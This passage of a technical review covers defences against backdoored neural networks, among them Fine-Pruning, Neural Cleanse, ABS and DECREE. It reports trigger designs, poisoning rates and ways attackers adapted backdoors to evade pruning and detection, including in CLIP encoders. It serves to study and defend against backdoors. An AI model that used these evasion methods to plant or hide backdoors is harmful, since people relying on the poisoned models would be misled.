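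$$s_j = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D} a_j(x).$$

The networks use the ReLU function, which outputs zero for a negative input and leaves a positive one unchanged. Activations are therefore never negative, so a score near zero means the neuron is dormant or nearly dormant on almost all clean inputs.

Fine-Pruning ranks neurons by how inactive they are on clean inputs. It aims to remove the neurons that respond to the trigger, but it never measures that response, so the defender needs no triggered inputs but also can't use the method to learn whether the network had a backdoor. Liu and colleagues used triggered inputs only to study the backdoors and to check whether the repair had worked.

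Fine-Pruning removes neurons only from the last convolutional layer because later layers represent features more sparsely, so removing a neuron there has a larger effect on the network's behaviour.

### Three phases of pruning

In the experiments, pruning went through roughly three phases. The first removed neurons that were silent on both clean and triggered inputs, so neither accuracy nor the attack success rate changed. The second removed neurons that the trigger activated but clean inputs didn't, so the attack success rate dropped sharply while accuracy stayed about the same. The third removed neurons that the network used on clean inputs, and accuracy began to fall.

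A defender can measure only accuracy, which hardly changes during the first two phases. The algorithm therefore prunes until accuracy falls, which is the first sign that the second phase may be over. Stopping earlier could leave the backdoor working, because attack success dropped sharply only after Liu and colleagues had removed between 68% and 82% of the layer's neurons.

Pruning without fine-tuning cut the attack success rate from 99% to 0% for faces, from 77% to 13% for speech and from 98% to 35% for traffic signs. Pruning stopped when accuracy had fallen by four points.

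### Why fine-tuning alone can leave a backdoor intact

Fine-tuning on clean data may not be enough by itself, even though it gives the network many more examples of correct behaviour and none of the trigger. This is because training changes a weight in proportion to its gradient, which measures how much a small change in that weight would change the error.

Take a neuron $j$ with incoming weights $w_j$. It computes $z_j = w_j \cdot a_{\text{prev}} + b_j$ from the previous layer's activations and outputs $a_j = \max(0, z_j)$. Let $L$ be the error on a clean input, and let $u_{kj}$ be the weight from neuron $j$ to neuron $k$ in the next layer. The gradients are

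$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_j} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial a_j}\,\mathbf{1}[z_j > 0]\,a_{\text{prev}}, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial u_{kj}} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial z_k}\,a_j,$$

where $\mathbf{1}[z_j > 0]$ is 1 if the neuron is active and 0 if it isn't. For a dormant neuron, both gradients are zero. Suppose a neuron fires only when a stop sign has a sticker on it. Clean signs never activate it, so fine-tuning on clean signs changes neither the weights that detect the sticker nor the weights that turn the detection into a wrong label.

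Pruning removes exactly the neurons that fine-tuning can't reach, so Liu and colleagues describe the two steps as complementary.

The argument covers only the dormant neuron's own weights, though. Fine-tuning also changes earlier layers, which can alter the neuron's input, and other weights in later layers, which can outweigh its output. A backdoor in dormant neurons may therefore survive fine-tuning, but it isn't guaranteed to.

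### Faces, spoken digits and traffic signs

Liu and colleagues tested the defence on three backdoors from earlier work:

- **Faces.** The network identified 1,283 people. The trigger was a particular pair of sunglasses, which made the network identify any wearer as one chosen person. The poisoned samples came from photographs of 180 people.
- **Speech.** The network recognised spoken digits. A noise pattern made it output the next digit up, so this was an all-to-all attack. The attackers' 300 poisoned recordings joined 3,000 clean ones.
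- **Traffic signs.** The network found and classified American road signs. The trigger was a Post-it note, and the attack was untargeted. A stickered copy of every training image, with a random wrong label, went into the training set, so half of the data was poisoned.

The table gives attack success rates, with clean accuracy in brackets.

| Task | No defence | Fine-tuning only | Fine-Pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
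| Faces | 100% (97.8%) | 0% (97.8%) | 0% (97.8%) |
| Speech | 77.0% (99.0%) | 43.5% (99.0%) | 2.0% (98.8%) |
| Traffic signs | 99.1% (84.9%) | 92.1% (85.7%) | 28.8% (87.3%) |

The speech recognition results are the best evidence for combining pruning and fine-tuning. The attack success rate was 43.5% after fine-tuning alone, 13% after pruning alone, and 2% after both. The face recognition results are little help in judging the combination, because fine-tuning alone removed that backdoor completely. They also show that the gradient argument doesn't predict every case.

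Fine-pruning is least effective on traffic signs. For this untargeted attack, Liu and colleagues define success as the share of clean accuracy that the trigger destroys, or $1 - A_{\text{triggered}}/A_{\text{clean}}$. The table's figures imply that the network classified fewer than 1% of stickered signs correctly before the repair and about 62% afterwards, compared with 87% of clean signs. This is a large improvement, but a sticker would still cause many errors. Most of the improvement came from pruning, which had already reduced the attack's success rate to 35%.

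Liu and colleagues point out that an untargeted attack is harder to defend against because any wrong label counts as a success. The amount of poisoned data may matter too, but they didn't vary it.

The repair was cheap. Fine-tuning took minutes on the hardware they used, while training a large image network from scratch could take days.

### What fine-tuning adds against a prepared attacker

An attacker who expects pruning can build a backdoor that survives pruning alone. Such a backdoor has to depend on neurons that clean inputs also activate, because pruning removes the others. Those shared neurons get gradients during fine-tuning on clean data, which can overwrite their part in the backdoor.

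To compare defences, Liu and colleagues treat the contest as a game in which the defender's utility is clean accuracy minus attack success rate. The attacker wants this number to be as low as possible. For speech, the utilities are:

| Defender's choice | Ordinary attack | Attack designed to survive pruning |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 0.555 | 0.468 |
| Fine-Pruning | 0.968 | 0.986 |

Fine-Pruning is better than fine-tuning against both attacks, so the defender should choose it even without knowing which attack to expect. Its worst result is 0.968, compared with 0.468 for fine-tuning. The attacker gains nothing by preparing for pruning, since the attack designed for pruning does slightly worse against Fine-Pruning than the ordinary one.

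The paper's explanation does not match all of these results. The paper says fine-tuning and Fine-Pruning work equally well against the designed attack, so the reason to prune is that an attacker who expected only fine-tuning would choose the ordinary attack. In the speech experiment, however, the designed attack still succeeded 52% of the time after fine-tuning and 0% after Fine-Pruning. The explanation fits the traffic-sign results better. Fine-tuning left the ordinary attack with a 92% success rate and the designed attack with 42%, while Fine-Pruning left them with 29% and 37%. For faces, the choice of defense makes almost no difference.

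The utility measure also gives a point of accuracy the same weight as a point of attack success, but few users would weigh them equally. A company running a face-recognition lock would presumably give up several points of accuracy to keep one intruder out.

Liu and colleagues don't claim that fine-tuning always removes any part of the backdoor left after pruning. Fine-tuning starts from weights that the attacker chose, and it may settle on a nearby solution that still contains the backdoor. They suggest adding random noise to the weights first. With enough noise, fine-tuning amounts to training from scratch, which would remove the backdoor but require most of the computation that fine-tuning avoids. They leave open how much noise a defender would need.

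### Do backdoors have their own neurons?

Ranking neurons by how inactive they are on clean inputs works best if the backdoor and the ordinary task use different neurons. The attack designed to survive pruning had already shown that the two can share neurons when an attacker intends it, and a 2019 study found heavy sharing in a network whose attackers had not tried to cause it. Sharing is possible because a ReLU neuron can output any non-negative number, so a network may represent a trigger by how strongly a neuron fires as well as by which neurons fire.

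In *Walling up Backdoors in Intrusion Detection Systems*, Bachl, Hartl and colleagues (2019) trained networks to recognise attacks in internet traffic. Their trigger was a slight variation in one packet header field that almost never varies within a normal connection. Malicious traffic with this variation passed as harmless at least 99.8% of the time on both datasets. The networks had five fully connected layers of 512 neurons each and no convolutional layers.

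Bachl and colleagues pruned the neurons with the lowest average activation, first across all layers, then only in the last layer and then only in the first. They used a large trusted set, a quarter of the size of the training set. None of these versions removed the backdoor, and pruning too many neurons reduced accuracy on normal data. They then looked for an incidental cause by ranking neurons by how often they were active instead of how strongly, checking whether dropout (a training method that switches off random neurons) was responsible, and reversing the backdoor so that harmless traffic looked malicious, but pruning still failed.

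Bachl and colleagues next measured how closely each neuron's activation correlated with the presence of the trigger. They found no tendency for neurons pruned early to have high correlations and those pruned late to have low ones, which is the pattern expected if pruning worked as intended. Many neurons had intermediate correlations, so they infer that most neurons served both the backdoor and the ordinary task.

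That inference is slightly hasty. A neuron used only for the backdoor could still have an intermediate correlation if it responded more strongly to some triggered inputs than to others. Correlation also can't establish that a neuron contributes to the wrong answer. The failure of pruning is stronger evidence, because it shows that silence on clean data didn't identify the neurons the backdoor relied on.

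Fine-tuning did no better. It lowered the backdoor's success only slightly and took more computation than training a new network. Bachl and colleagues tried many versions of Fine-Pruning, but only pruning part of the first layer and then fine-tuning had a noticeable effect, mainly on one of the two datasets. They suspect the first layer mattered because the trigger was so simple.

The same idea worked better in random forests, which are collections of decision trees. Each tree sends an input through a series of yes-or-no questions to one end point, called a leaf. Bachl and colleagues removed the leaves that clean data used least. On one dataset, the backdoor's success rate fell towards zero, and accuracy stayed above 99% even after removing 90% of the leaves. On the other dataset, the backdoor still worked about 30% of the time, because some normal traffic also had the variation used as the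 trigger. A plausible reason pruning worked better in forests than in neural networks is that an input reaches only one leaf in each tree but can activate hundreds of neurons in a network, so a tree separates rare inputs from common ones more cleanly.

The lack of convolutional layers may also explain some of the trouble. *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models* (2021), which ranks neurons by sensitivity instead of inactivity, compared pruning in the convolutional and fully connected layers of a small digit classifier. Pruning two neurons in the last convolutional layer cut the attack success rate to 0.43% and left accuracy at 99.0%. Pruning 150 of the 512 neurons in the fully connected layer left the attack success rate at 4.42% and accuracy at only 92.5%.

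But convolutional networks have shared neurons too. *Rethinking Pruning for Backdoor Mitigation* (2024) removed single filters (the weights that produce one channel) from a backdoored ResNet-18 and measured the change in error, which is a more direct test than a correlation. Removing some filters weakened the backdoor but also made the network worse at classifying clean images. *Magnitude-based Neuron Pruning for Backdoor Defense* (2024) reports the same overlap and calls such filters "hybrid". A hybrid filter is active on clean inputs, so Fine-Pruning would tend to keep it and rely on fine-tuning to correct it.

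*Rethinking Pruning for Backdoor Mitigation* notes that the effects of removing several filters don't simply add up. Removing filters one at a time is therefore limited too, because Fine-Pruning may remove hundreds.

### Retests on newer attacks and networks

Fine-Pruning is still a standard point of comparison. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences and found it was the third most common baseline. They didn't include it among the defences they re-ran, but other recent studies have tested it on attacks and networks that didn't exist in 2018.

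*Backdoor Mitigation via Invertible Pruning Masks* (Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues, 2025) covers eight attacks, four convolutional architectures, three image datasets and three poisoning rates. The defender gets 2, 10 or 100 clean images per class, which for CIFAR-10 means 20, 100 or 1,000 images in total.

| Clean images per class | Median attack success after Fine-Pruning | Median loss of clean accuracy | Median shortfall in recovery |
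|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 29.5% | 3.2% | 66.5% |
| 10 | 6.0% | 6.2% | 56.1% |
| 100 | 12.4% | 0.4% | 36.7% |

The last column measures how far the repaired network falls short of classifying triggered images correctly, with zero as the ideal. The attack success rate does not measure this, because a repaired network may stop giving a stickered stop sign the attacker's label and still fail to recognise it as a stop sign.

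Attack success was higher with 100 images per class than with 10, and the paper doesn't explain why. Gentler repair could be the reason, since accuracy also fell much less with 100 images. Even so, Fine-Pruning had a lower median attack success rate than five newer pruning methods at all three data sizes.

The study's own method did better, with medians between 4.2% and 5.6%. Dunnett and colleagues assume that the backdoor and the ordinary task share most of the network, so their method prunes only from a smaller set of parts that it selects as strongly tied to one task or the other. Its success fits the evidence for hybrid filters, although the method also differs from Fine-Pruning in other ways.

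A median can hide complete failures against particular attacks. In *TARE*, Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026) repeated the poisoning, training and repair several times for each attack, using CIFAR-10, a 10% poisoning rate and one type of convolutional network. They counted a backdoor as removed if the attack success rate fell to 5% or less. Fine-Pruning succeeded in all 11 runs against the simple patch from BadNets, but in at most one of 23 runs against four other attacks combined. Fine-tuning and a related method called NAD also had 23 runs each against those four attacks, and only one of the 69 runs across the three methods succeeded.

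The four attacks spread their triggers over the whole image, for instance as a faint overlay or a reflection. This is at most part of the explanation, because WaNet also alters the whole image, and the same three methods removed it in 21 of 24 attempts.

How the attacker trains the network also affects how often these methods work. Training usually ends with a gradual reduction in the learning rate, the size of each weight update. With this reduction, the three methods removed the BadNets backdoor in all 33 attempts, but in only 15 of 33 when Xu and colleagues kept the rate constant and changed nothing else.

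The same experiments suggest why accuracy sometimes rises after Fine-Pruning, as it did for the traffic signs in 2018. Xu and colleagues applied Fine-Pruning to networks with practically no poison in their training data. It raised accuracy by nearly two points in networks trained at a constant learning rate, but lowered it by about one point when the learning rate had fallen during training, as it usually does. So the gain can come from giving an undertrained network more training, and doesn't show that a backdoor can be removed without hurting accuracy.

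Most downloaded models probably have no backdoor, so a cautious defender will often repair a model that doesn't need it. Xu and colleagues found that repairing such a model lowered accuracy by 3.79 points when the defender had 1% of the clean data and by 0.28 points with all of it.

Fine-Pruning did worst on object detectors, which locate and name several objects in an image. *Backdoor Mitigation in Object Detection via Adversarial Fine-Tuning* (Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues, 2026) tested three detectors, one based on a transformer, the architecture that language models use. Some backdoors made the detector mislabel an object with a trigger on it, and others made it miss the object. The defender had about 5% of the clean training data.

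After pruning and fine-tuning, the median attack success rate was still 94.7% on everyday photographs and 74.7% on street scenes with traffic signs. With fine-tuning alone, the rates were 94.5% and 72.2%, so pruning didn't help. Dunnett and colleagues then tried pruning more heavily without fine-tuning. To get the attack success rate below 50%, they had to prune so much that the detectors stopped working properly, and even then the detectors didn't recognise the triggered objects. Against backdoors that make objects disappear, more pruning only increased the attack success rate, since a damaged detector misses more objects anyway.

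## Neural Cleanse, ABS and DECREE: searching for a trigger to find what responds to it

Fine-Pruning never measures how neurons respond to the trigger, because the defender has no triggered inputs. Trigger inversion uses optimisation to search for a substitute, a small change to the input that has the same effect as the attacker's trigger. If the search succeeds too easily, the model probably has a backdoor, and the defender can use the recovered pattern to find the neurons responsible for the backdoor.

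*Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) introduced the standard version of the trigger search. The defender needs white-box access and a set of correctly labelled clean images.

### A small mask for every class

Neural Cleanse checks for a backdoor by taking each class in turn and looking for the smallest change that makes the network assign all images to that class. Making a clean network call every traffic sign a speed-limit sign would require painting over much of each picture, but in a network with the sticker backdoor, adding the sticker is enough.

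It describes a change by a pattern $\Delta$, which gives a colour for every pixel, and a mask $m$, which gives a number from 0 to 1 for every pixel. Where the mask is 0 the original pixel stays, and where it is 1 the pattern replaces it:

$$A(x, m, \Delta) = (1 - m)\odot x + m \odot \Delta,$$

where $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. For a candidate class $t$, the search solves

$$\min_{m,\,\Delta}\;\; \ell\big(t,\, f(A(x, m, \Delta))\big) + \lambda\,\|m\|_1$$

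over the clean images $x$. The first term is large when the network's output $f$ doesn't favour class $t$. The second is the sum of the mask's entries, which is roughly the number of pixels replaced. The weight $\lambda$ changes during the search so that the trigger still sends more than 99% of the images to class $t$.

The attacker's trigger is already a solution for the real target class, so the best mask for that class should be no larger than the trigger. The other classes have no planted trigger that would allow such a small mask.

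### Testing for an abnormally small mask

The search produces one mask per class, and the defender has to decide whether the smallest is small enough to be suspicious. Wang and colleagues use the median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median distance of the mask sizes from their own median. If $s_t$ is the size of the mask for class $t$, its anomaly index is

$$\frac{|s_t - \text{median}(s)|}{1.4826 \times \text{MAD}}.$$

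The constant makes the denominator comparable to a standard deviation when the sizes are normally distributed. Neural Cleanse flags a class if its index is above 2 and its mask is smaller than the median.

Suppose a ten-class network gives mask sizes of 12, 84, 90, 94, 98, 102, 106, 110, 116 and 120. The median is 100 and the MAD is 10, so the first class has an index of 88/14.8, or about 5.9. The next smallest has an index of 1.1. With an ordinary mean and standard deviation, the first class would be only 2.8 standard deviations below the mean, because the outlier inflates the spread.

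Wang and colleagues tested six backdoored image classifiers. In four of them, which recognise digits, German traffic signs or faces, they planted a backdoor triggered by a white square covering about 1% of the image. The other two were face-recognition networks from an earlier attack, which designs its trigger to excite particular neurons and then retrains the network. All six had an anomaly index above 3, and their clean counterparts were all below 2.

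The test is better at deciding whether a network has a backdoor than at identifying the target. In a network that recognises 1,283 people, it flagged the true target and 23 clean classes. That isn't surprising with so many classes. If mask sizes were normally distributed, a cut-off of 2 would flag about 2% of clean classes by chance, or 29 in this network. (The clean version of the same network had no flagged classes, so the sizes can't follow that distribution closely.)

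The recovered triggers looked much like the planted squares and appeared in the same place, but were often smaller. In one face-recognition network, the original square covered 576 pixels and the recovered mask had a size of 171. For the two networks from the earlier attack, the recovered masks were less than a sixth the size of the real triggers and differed from them in position and appearance. The search finds a pattern that activates the backdoor, but that pattern may differ from the attacker's trigger.

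### Pruning the neurons that respond

With a recovered trigger, a defender can compare each neuron's activation with and without it. Neural Cleanse ranks the neurons of the second-to-last layer by this difference and prunes from the top. For neuron $j$ and a clean set $D$, the comparison can be written as

$$r_j = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D}\Big[a_j\big(A(x, m, \Delta)\big) - a_j(x)\Big].$$

Pruning stops when the network no longer responds to the recovered trigger. The defender can therefore test directly whether the attack still works, provided that the recovered trigger is a good substitute for the real one. Fine-Pruning has to rely on falling accuracy to decide when to stop.

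On traffic signs, the top-ranked 1% of neurons had an average activation of 43 on clean images, 270 with the recovered trigger and 304 with the real one. The attack still worked after Wang and colleagues set all the other neurons in the layer to zero, so this 1% was enough to run the backdoor. Because lower-ranked neurons could also activate it, the team had to prune about 30% of the layer to bring the attack success rate close to zero, which lowered accuracy by five points.

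Pruning worked better in the last convolutional layer than in the second-to-last layer. In the 1,283-person network, the second-to-last layer has only 160 neurons, and pruning it until the attack success rate fell to 1.6% cut accuracy from 97.6% to 81.4%. In all four networks with planted squares, removing at most 8% of the neurons in the last convolutional layer reduced attack success to below 1% and lowered accuracy by less than 0.8 points.

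Pruning worked poorly on the two networks whose recovered triggers did not look like the real ones. In one, removing 30% of the neurons cut the recovered trigger's success rate to 10.1%, but the real trigger still worked 87.3% of the time. A defender who tested only the recovered trigger would have thought the repair was nearly complete.

The second repair Wang and colleagues propose is to remove the backdoor by fine-tuning. They take a tenth of the clean training data (all of it for one small dataset), add the recovered trigger to a fifth of those images, keep the correct labels, and fine-tune for one pass. The table gives the real trigger's success rate, with fine-tuning on clean images alone for comparison.

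| Network | Before repair | Fine-tuned with recovered trigger | Fine-tuned on clean images only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 99.9% | 0.6% | 93.4% |
| Traffic signs | 97.4% | 0.1% | 95.7% |
| Faces, 1,283 people | 97.2% | 6.7% | 95.1% |
| Faces, 65 people | 97.0% | 6.1% | 93.3% |
| Earlier attack, square | 99.9% | 3.7% | 10.9% |
| Earlier attack, watermark | 97.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

For the first four networks, nearly all of the improvement came from using the recovered trigger. Accuracy fell by at most 3.6 points, with the largest drop on traffic signs. The trigger added little for the last two networks. Wang and colleagues attribute this to an attack that depends on a few precisely adjusted neurons, which clean training can easily reset.

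### When the smallest mask gives nothing away

An attacker can defeat the size test by using a big trigger. On traffic signs, Wang and colleagues could detect white squares up to 14 by 14 pixels, or 19% of the image. With larger squares, the mask for the target class was about as large as the masks for the other classes. The limit depends on how hard it is to turn one clean class into another, so it varies by task, from 18% of the image for digits to 39% for the 1,283-person network.

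Planting many backdoors also hides each of them, because a small mask stands out only if most masks are large. On traffic signs, the test became unreliable once more than eight of the 43 classes had their own trigger. The search still recovered all the triggers, and all the infected classes had smaller masks than the clean ones. A defender who looked at the masks, or who repaired every class without testing, could still have removed the backdoors. With all 43 classes infected, repairing them all cut the average attack success rate to 2.8%.

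If several triggers lead to the same class, one search finds only one of them. Wang and colleagues planted nine square triggers in different positions and needed three rounds of search and repair to bring the attack success rate of every trigger below 5%.

The method also assumes that the trigger works on images from every class. Some backdoors affect only one source class, such as stop signs, and all-to-all attacks send each class to a different target class. Finding these backdoors requires searching every pair of source and target classes. With 43 classes, that means 1,806 searches instead of 43. Wang and colleagues found one such backdoor in a digit classifier. They suggested testing classes in groups to save time, but didn't evaluate this in detail.

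Even the ordinary search is slow when there are many classes. Searching the 1,283-person network took 5.2 hours on one graphics processor, and searching the larger face-recognition networks, with 2,622 classes, could take up to 17 days. Running a short search on every class and a full one on only 200 (the 100 most suspicious and 100 chosen at random) cut the time for the 1,283-person network to 1.3 hours.

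### Artificial Brain Stimulation

Neural Cleanse looks inside the network only after it has found a trigger. Artificial Brain Stimulation (*ABS*; Liu, Lee and colleagues, 2019) instead starts by looking for neurons that have too much influence over one class, then tries to build a trigger from each. It is named after the practice of applying current to a living brain to learn what its parts do.

ABS works on the finished network with as little as one clean image per class:

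1. Run a clean image through the network and record every activation.
2. Choose one neuron and hold the rest of its layer at the recorded values. Vary the chosen neuron's activation and watch the score for each class.
3. Repeat with the other images, and look for a neuron that raises the same class's score every time.
4. Take the ten most suspicious neurons and try to construct an input trigger that activates each of them.
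5. Test each trigger on clean images that played no part in building it.

Liu and colleagues illustrate step 2 with a neuron whose activation is 20 on a picture of an aeroplane. Raising the activation to 70 lifts the score for "car" from 0.1 to 1.2, which changes the network's prediction. If the same happens with pictures from every other class, the neuron is a candidate.

Let $Z_t(x)$ be the network's ordinary score for class $t$ on image $x$, and $Z_t(x; j = v)$ the score after setting neuron $j$ to the value $v$. The neuron's lift for that class is

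$$\text{lift}_t(j) = \min_{x\,:\,y \neq t}\Big[\max_v Z_t(x;\, j = v) - Z_t(x)\Big].$$

Taking the minimum over images excludes neurons that push only some images towards class $t$. ABS then ranks each neuron by the difference between its largest and second-largest lift. A neuron that detects wheels might raise both "car" and "truck", while a backdoor neuron should raise only the target.

With ReLU neurons, each curve of score against activation consists of straight pieces. The number of pieces can grow exponentially with the number of layers, so ABS samples the curve at intervals instead of calculating it exactly. It adds points wherever neighbouring samples don't lie on a straight line, to avoid missing a narrow peak.

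### From a neuron to a trigger

Step 4 exists because setting a neuron by hand can give it a value that no real input would produce. In one digit classifier, a harmless neuron and a backdoor neuron had similar curves, so both were candidates. But when Liu and colleagues ran all the inputs through the network, including poisoned ones, the harmless neuron never went above 1.8, which was too low to have any effect. A poisoned image raised the backdoor neuron to 10.4.

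To build a trigger, ABS optimises a mask and a pattern as Neural Cleanse does, but with a different goal. If $f_1$ is the candidate neuron's activation and $f_2$ is the total change in the rest of its layer, it minimises

$$w_1 f_2 - w_2 f_1 + w_3\,\|m\|_1,$$

where the $w$'s are fixed weights, and adds a heavy penalty if the mask exceeds a chosen size. Ordinary neurons share their inputs with many others, so it is hard to excite one without disturbing its neighbours. A backdoor neuron should be easier to isolate, since the trigger has to work whatever else is in the picture.

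A trigger can also be a photo filter that recolours the whole image, so there is no patch to find. For these attacks, ABS searches for a simple transformation that combines each pixel with the maximum, minimum and average of its surroundings.

The final score is the share of test images that the model assigns to the suspected class when the constructed trigger is added. ABS flags a model if a candidate neuron's score stands out from those of 100 randomly chosen neurons.

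### 321 models and their scores

Liu and colleagues scanned 177 backdoored and 144 clean models, mostly with one clean image per class. The triggers were patches that usually covered about 6% of the image, faint patterns over the whole image, and two Instagram filters.

| Dataset | Clean models | Highest clean score | Backdoored models | Backdoored scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 80 | 80% | 92 | 90–100% |
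| German traffic signs | 60 | 65% | 70 | 93–100% |
| ImageNet | 1 | 20% | 9 | 90–100% |
| Faces | 1 | 10% | 2 | 100% |
| Ages | 1 | 38% | 1 | 100% |
| American road signs | 1 | 5% | 3 | 77–98% |

The paper describes these results as a detection rate of over 90% in most cases, but the figures are trigger success scores. It doesn't report a false alarm rate or how many models the outlier test flagged. Going by the published scores, a single cut-off of 85% would raise no alarms among the 144 clean models and miss one backdoored road-sign detector, which scored 77%. Most of the scores for backdoored models cover three models at once, so they could hide individual misses.

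The clean models with the highest scores on CIFAR-10 had learned a shortcut on their own. ABS produced triggers that resembled antlers and made the networks classify images as deer, presumably because most deer in the training pictures have antlers. An attacker could exploit this shortcut in the same way as a backdoor.

That makes results on models of unknown origin hard to interpret. Liu and colleagues scanned 30 age and gender classifiers from a public repository. One age classifier scored 88%, while the other 14 scored at most 57%. The trigger found for it made it put people in the 25–32 age group. The scan couldn't show whether the classifier had a backdoor or just a serious flaw. A gender classifier scored 86%, but several others scored nearly as high.

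### How ABS compares with Neural Cleanse

On the same CIFAR-10 and traffic-sign models, Neural Cleanse did much worse. With one image per class, it identified the target in 7% to 33% of the attacks that used patches or faint patterns, depending on the network. With the full training set it managed 60% to 78%. Against photo filters it never exceeded 33%. (These ranges leave out a small traffic-sign network with only one backdoored version.)

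The comparison overstates the gap somewhat. The Neural Cleanse numbers are shares of backdoored models detected, while the ABS numbers are average trigger scores. The 6% patches were also difficult for Neural Cleanse in this setting. On one CIFAR-10 network, it detected every trigger covering up to 4% of the image, 40% of those covering 6%, and none that were larger. Liu and colleagues consider this consistent with the original paper, but Wang and colleagues had detected squares covering up to 19% of the image on traffic signs. The datasets and networks differ, so a defender can't rely on either limit.

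The result of a search also depends partly on chance. When Liu and colleagues ran Neural Cleanse repeatedly on a network whose target class was "airplane", about 60% of the runs produced something like the real trigger, a yellow rectangle. The rest produced a shape that probably represented a wing.

ABS also has a size limit, because the defender has to choose a maximum mask size. When the limit was at least as large as the trigger, scores on CIFAR-10 stayed at 85% or more, even for triggers covering a quarter of the image. With the limit at its usual 6%, a trigger covering 14% of the image scored only 33%. A larger limit would presumably also make it easier to build a working trigger for a clean model, but the experiment tested only backdoored models.

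ABS was faster than Neural Cleanse because it doesn't have to search for a trigger for every class. It scanned a 110-layer traffic-sign network in 26 minutes, compared with 14 hours for Neural Cleanse. It scanned a large face-recognition network in about five hours, while Neural Cleanse hadn't finished after four days.

### If no single neuron is responsible

ABS assumes that raising one neuron's activation is enough to reveal the backdoor. This can be true even though backdoors often share neurons with the ordinary task, because a shared neuron can still have an unusual effect when its activation is very high. Many neurons may also have the same effect. ABS found between two and eight usable neurons per backdoored model on average, and a trigger built from any one of them worked.

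A backdoor is harder to detect if it works only when several neurons fire together. Liu and colleagues tried to create such backdoors by penalising large differences between neurons, or between activations on clean and triggered inputs, during the attacker's training. They could still detect the resulting models, but had to build triggers for the top 40 neurons instead of the top ten. They stopped strengthening the penalty once accuracy had fallen by more than three points, so an attacker willing to accept a larger drop might be better able to avoid detection.

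In principle, ABS could stimulate groups of neurons, but the number of combinations is an obstacle. A layer of 512 neurons contains 130,816 pairs and over 22 million groups of three. Liu and colleagues leave open how to choose which groups to test.

Searching for backdoors that affect only one source class can produce false positives, because a pattern that only has to fool the network on one class is much easier to find by accident. ABS needed more images for these backdoors and found nine out of ten in a test network, but it also gave "deer" a perfect score on clean models.

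### DECREE: a search without classes

Many image systems start from a pretrained encoder, a network that turns each picture into a vector called an embedding. Pictures of similar things get similar embeddings, and users train a small classifier on these embeddings for their own task. If an attacker makes the encoder give every picture with a certain sticker the embedding of a truck, a classifier built on that encoder may label those pictures as trucks, even if its owner trained it only on clean data.

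An encoder has no classes for Neural Cleanse to search. A defender could train a classifier on top and scan that, but this is unreliable because the defender would have to guess which task the attacker had in mind. In *Detecting Backdoors in Pre-trained Encoders*, Feng, Tao and colleagues (2023) planted a backdoor whose target was a picture of the digit one. Neural Cleanse detected it in a classifier for digits, with an anomaly index of 2.18, but missed it in classifiers for everyday objects and traffic signs built on the same encoder, where the indices were 1.23 and 1.49. ABS also missed it in those two.

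DECREE, a method by Feng and colleagues, looks for a sign of a backdoor that doesn't depend on the task. When the trigger is added to pictures, a backdoored encoder gives them all nearly the same embedding. Feng and colleagues measured this with cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction, averaged over the embeddings of 1,024 random pictures. Adding the trigger raised the average from 0.24 to 0.99 in a backdoored encoder, but only from 0.22 to 0.29 in a clean one.

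DECREE looks for the smallest mask that has this effect. With $E$ for the encoder and $x'_p$ for picture $p$ after the change, it solves

$$\min_{m,\,\Delta}\;\|m\|_1 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{p=1}^{N}\sum_{q=1}^{N}\cos\big(E(x'_p),\, E(x'_q)\big) > 0.99.$$

The mask here works as in Neural Cleanse. (The formula printed in the paper has 0 and 1 the other way round, which would make the smallest mask cover the whole picture, so it can't be what the objective intends.)

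There is only one mask, so DECREE can't compare classes. It divides the mask's size by the largest that the input format allows:

$$\mathcal{PL}^1(E) = \frac{\|m\|_1}{\|\hat{x}\|_1},$$

where $\hat{x}$ is the input with the largest possible sum of pixel values. The score is roughly the share of the picture that has to change, and DECREE flags an encoder if it is below 0.1. A real trigger can be larger than that and still give a low score, because the encoder learns only part of it. A square covering 19% of the picture gave a score of 0.049.

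### 444 encoders

Feng and colleagues tested DECREE on 333 backdoored and 111 clean encoders. Most were trained on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet images, and the rest came from CLIP, OpenAI's model trained on 400 million pairs of images and captions. DECREE detected 330 of the backdoored encoders (99.1%) and wrongly flagged two clean ones (1.8%). The three it missed were all CLIP encoders whose target was a set of captions instead of an image. The captions have slightly different embeddings, so the embeddings of triggered images don't cluster as tightly.

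If backdoors are rare, even a low false alarm rate can make most alarms false. If one public encoder in a hundred had a backdoor, these rates would produce nearly two false alarms for every real detection.

DECREE's search normally used 1,000 unlabelled images, though 50 gave almost the same score in one test. It also worked with images from a dataset that the encoder had never seen. DECREE scanned a small encoder in 15 to 20 seconds, while Neural Cleanse and ABS took 3 to 10 minutes, plus an hour to train the classifier they needed.

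These results cover strong attacks with patch triggers. For image targets, Feng and colleagues kept only backdoored encoders with an attack success rate of at least 99%. DECREE detected one of three newer attacks. Of the two it missed, one worked less than 10% of the time, but the other spread its trigger over the whole image. Both scored about 0.23.

An attacker who knows how DECREE works can train the encoder to keep triggered embeddings apart. At a moderate setting, the attack success rate fell from 99.7% to 93.6%, and DECREE still detected the encoder with a score of 0.084. A stronger setting raised the score to 0.14 and evaded detection, but reduced attack success to 69.9%. That is a large loss for the attacker, although the backdoor could still do plenty of damage at that rate.

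### Later tests and successors

The largest test of trigger inversion came from TrojAI, a US intelligence research programme that ran competitions to detect backdoors in models the evaluators had held back. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, call trigger inversion arguably the most successful approach in those competitions, with acceptable results in more than half of the rounds. Its success evidently depends a lot on how a team carries out the search. In the four rounds on image classifiers, Purdue University's team had an AUROC of 0.90 to 0.92, while Indiana University's team, which also used trigger inversion, got 0.61 to 0.71 in three of those rounds.

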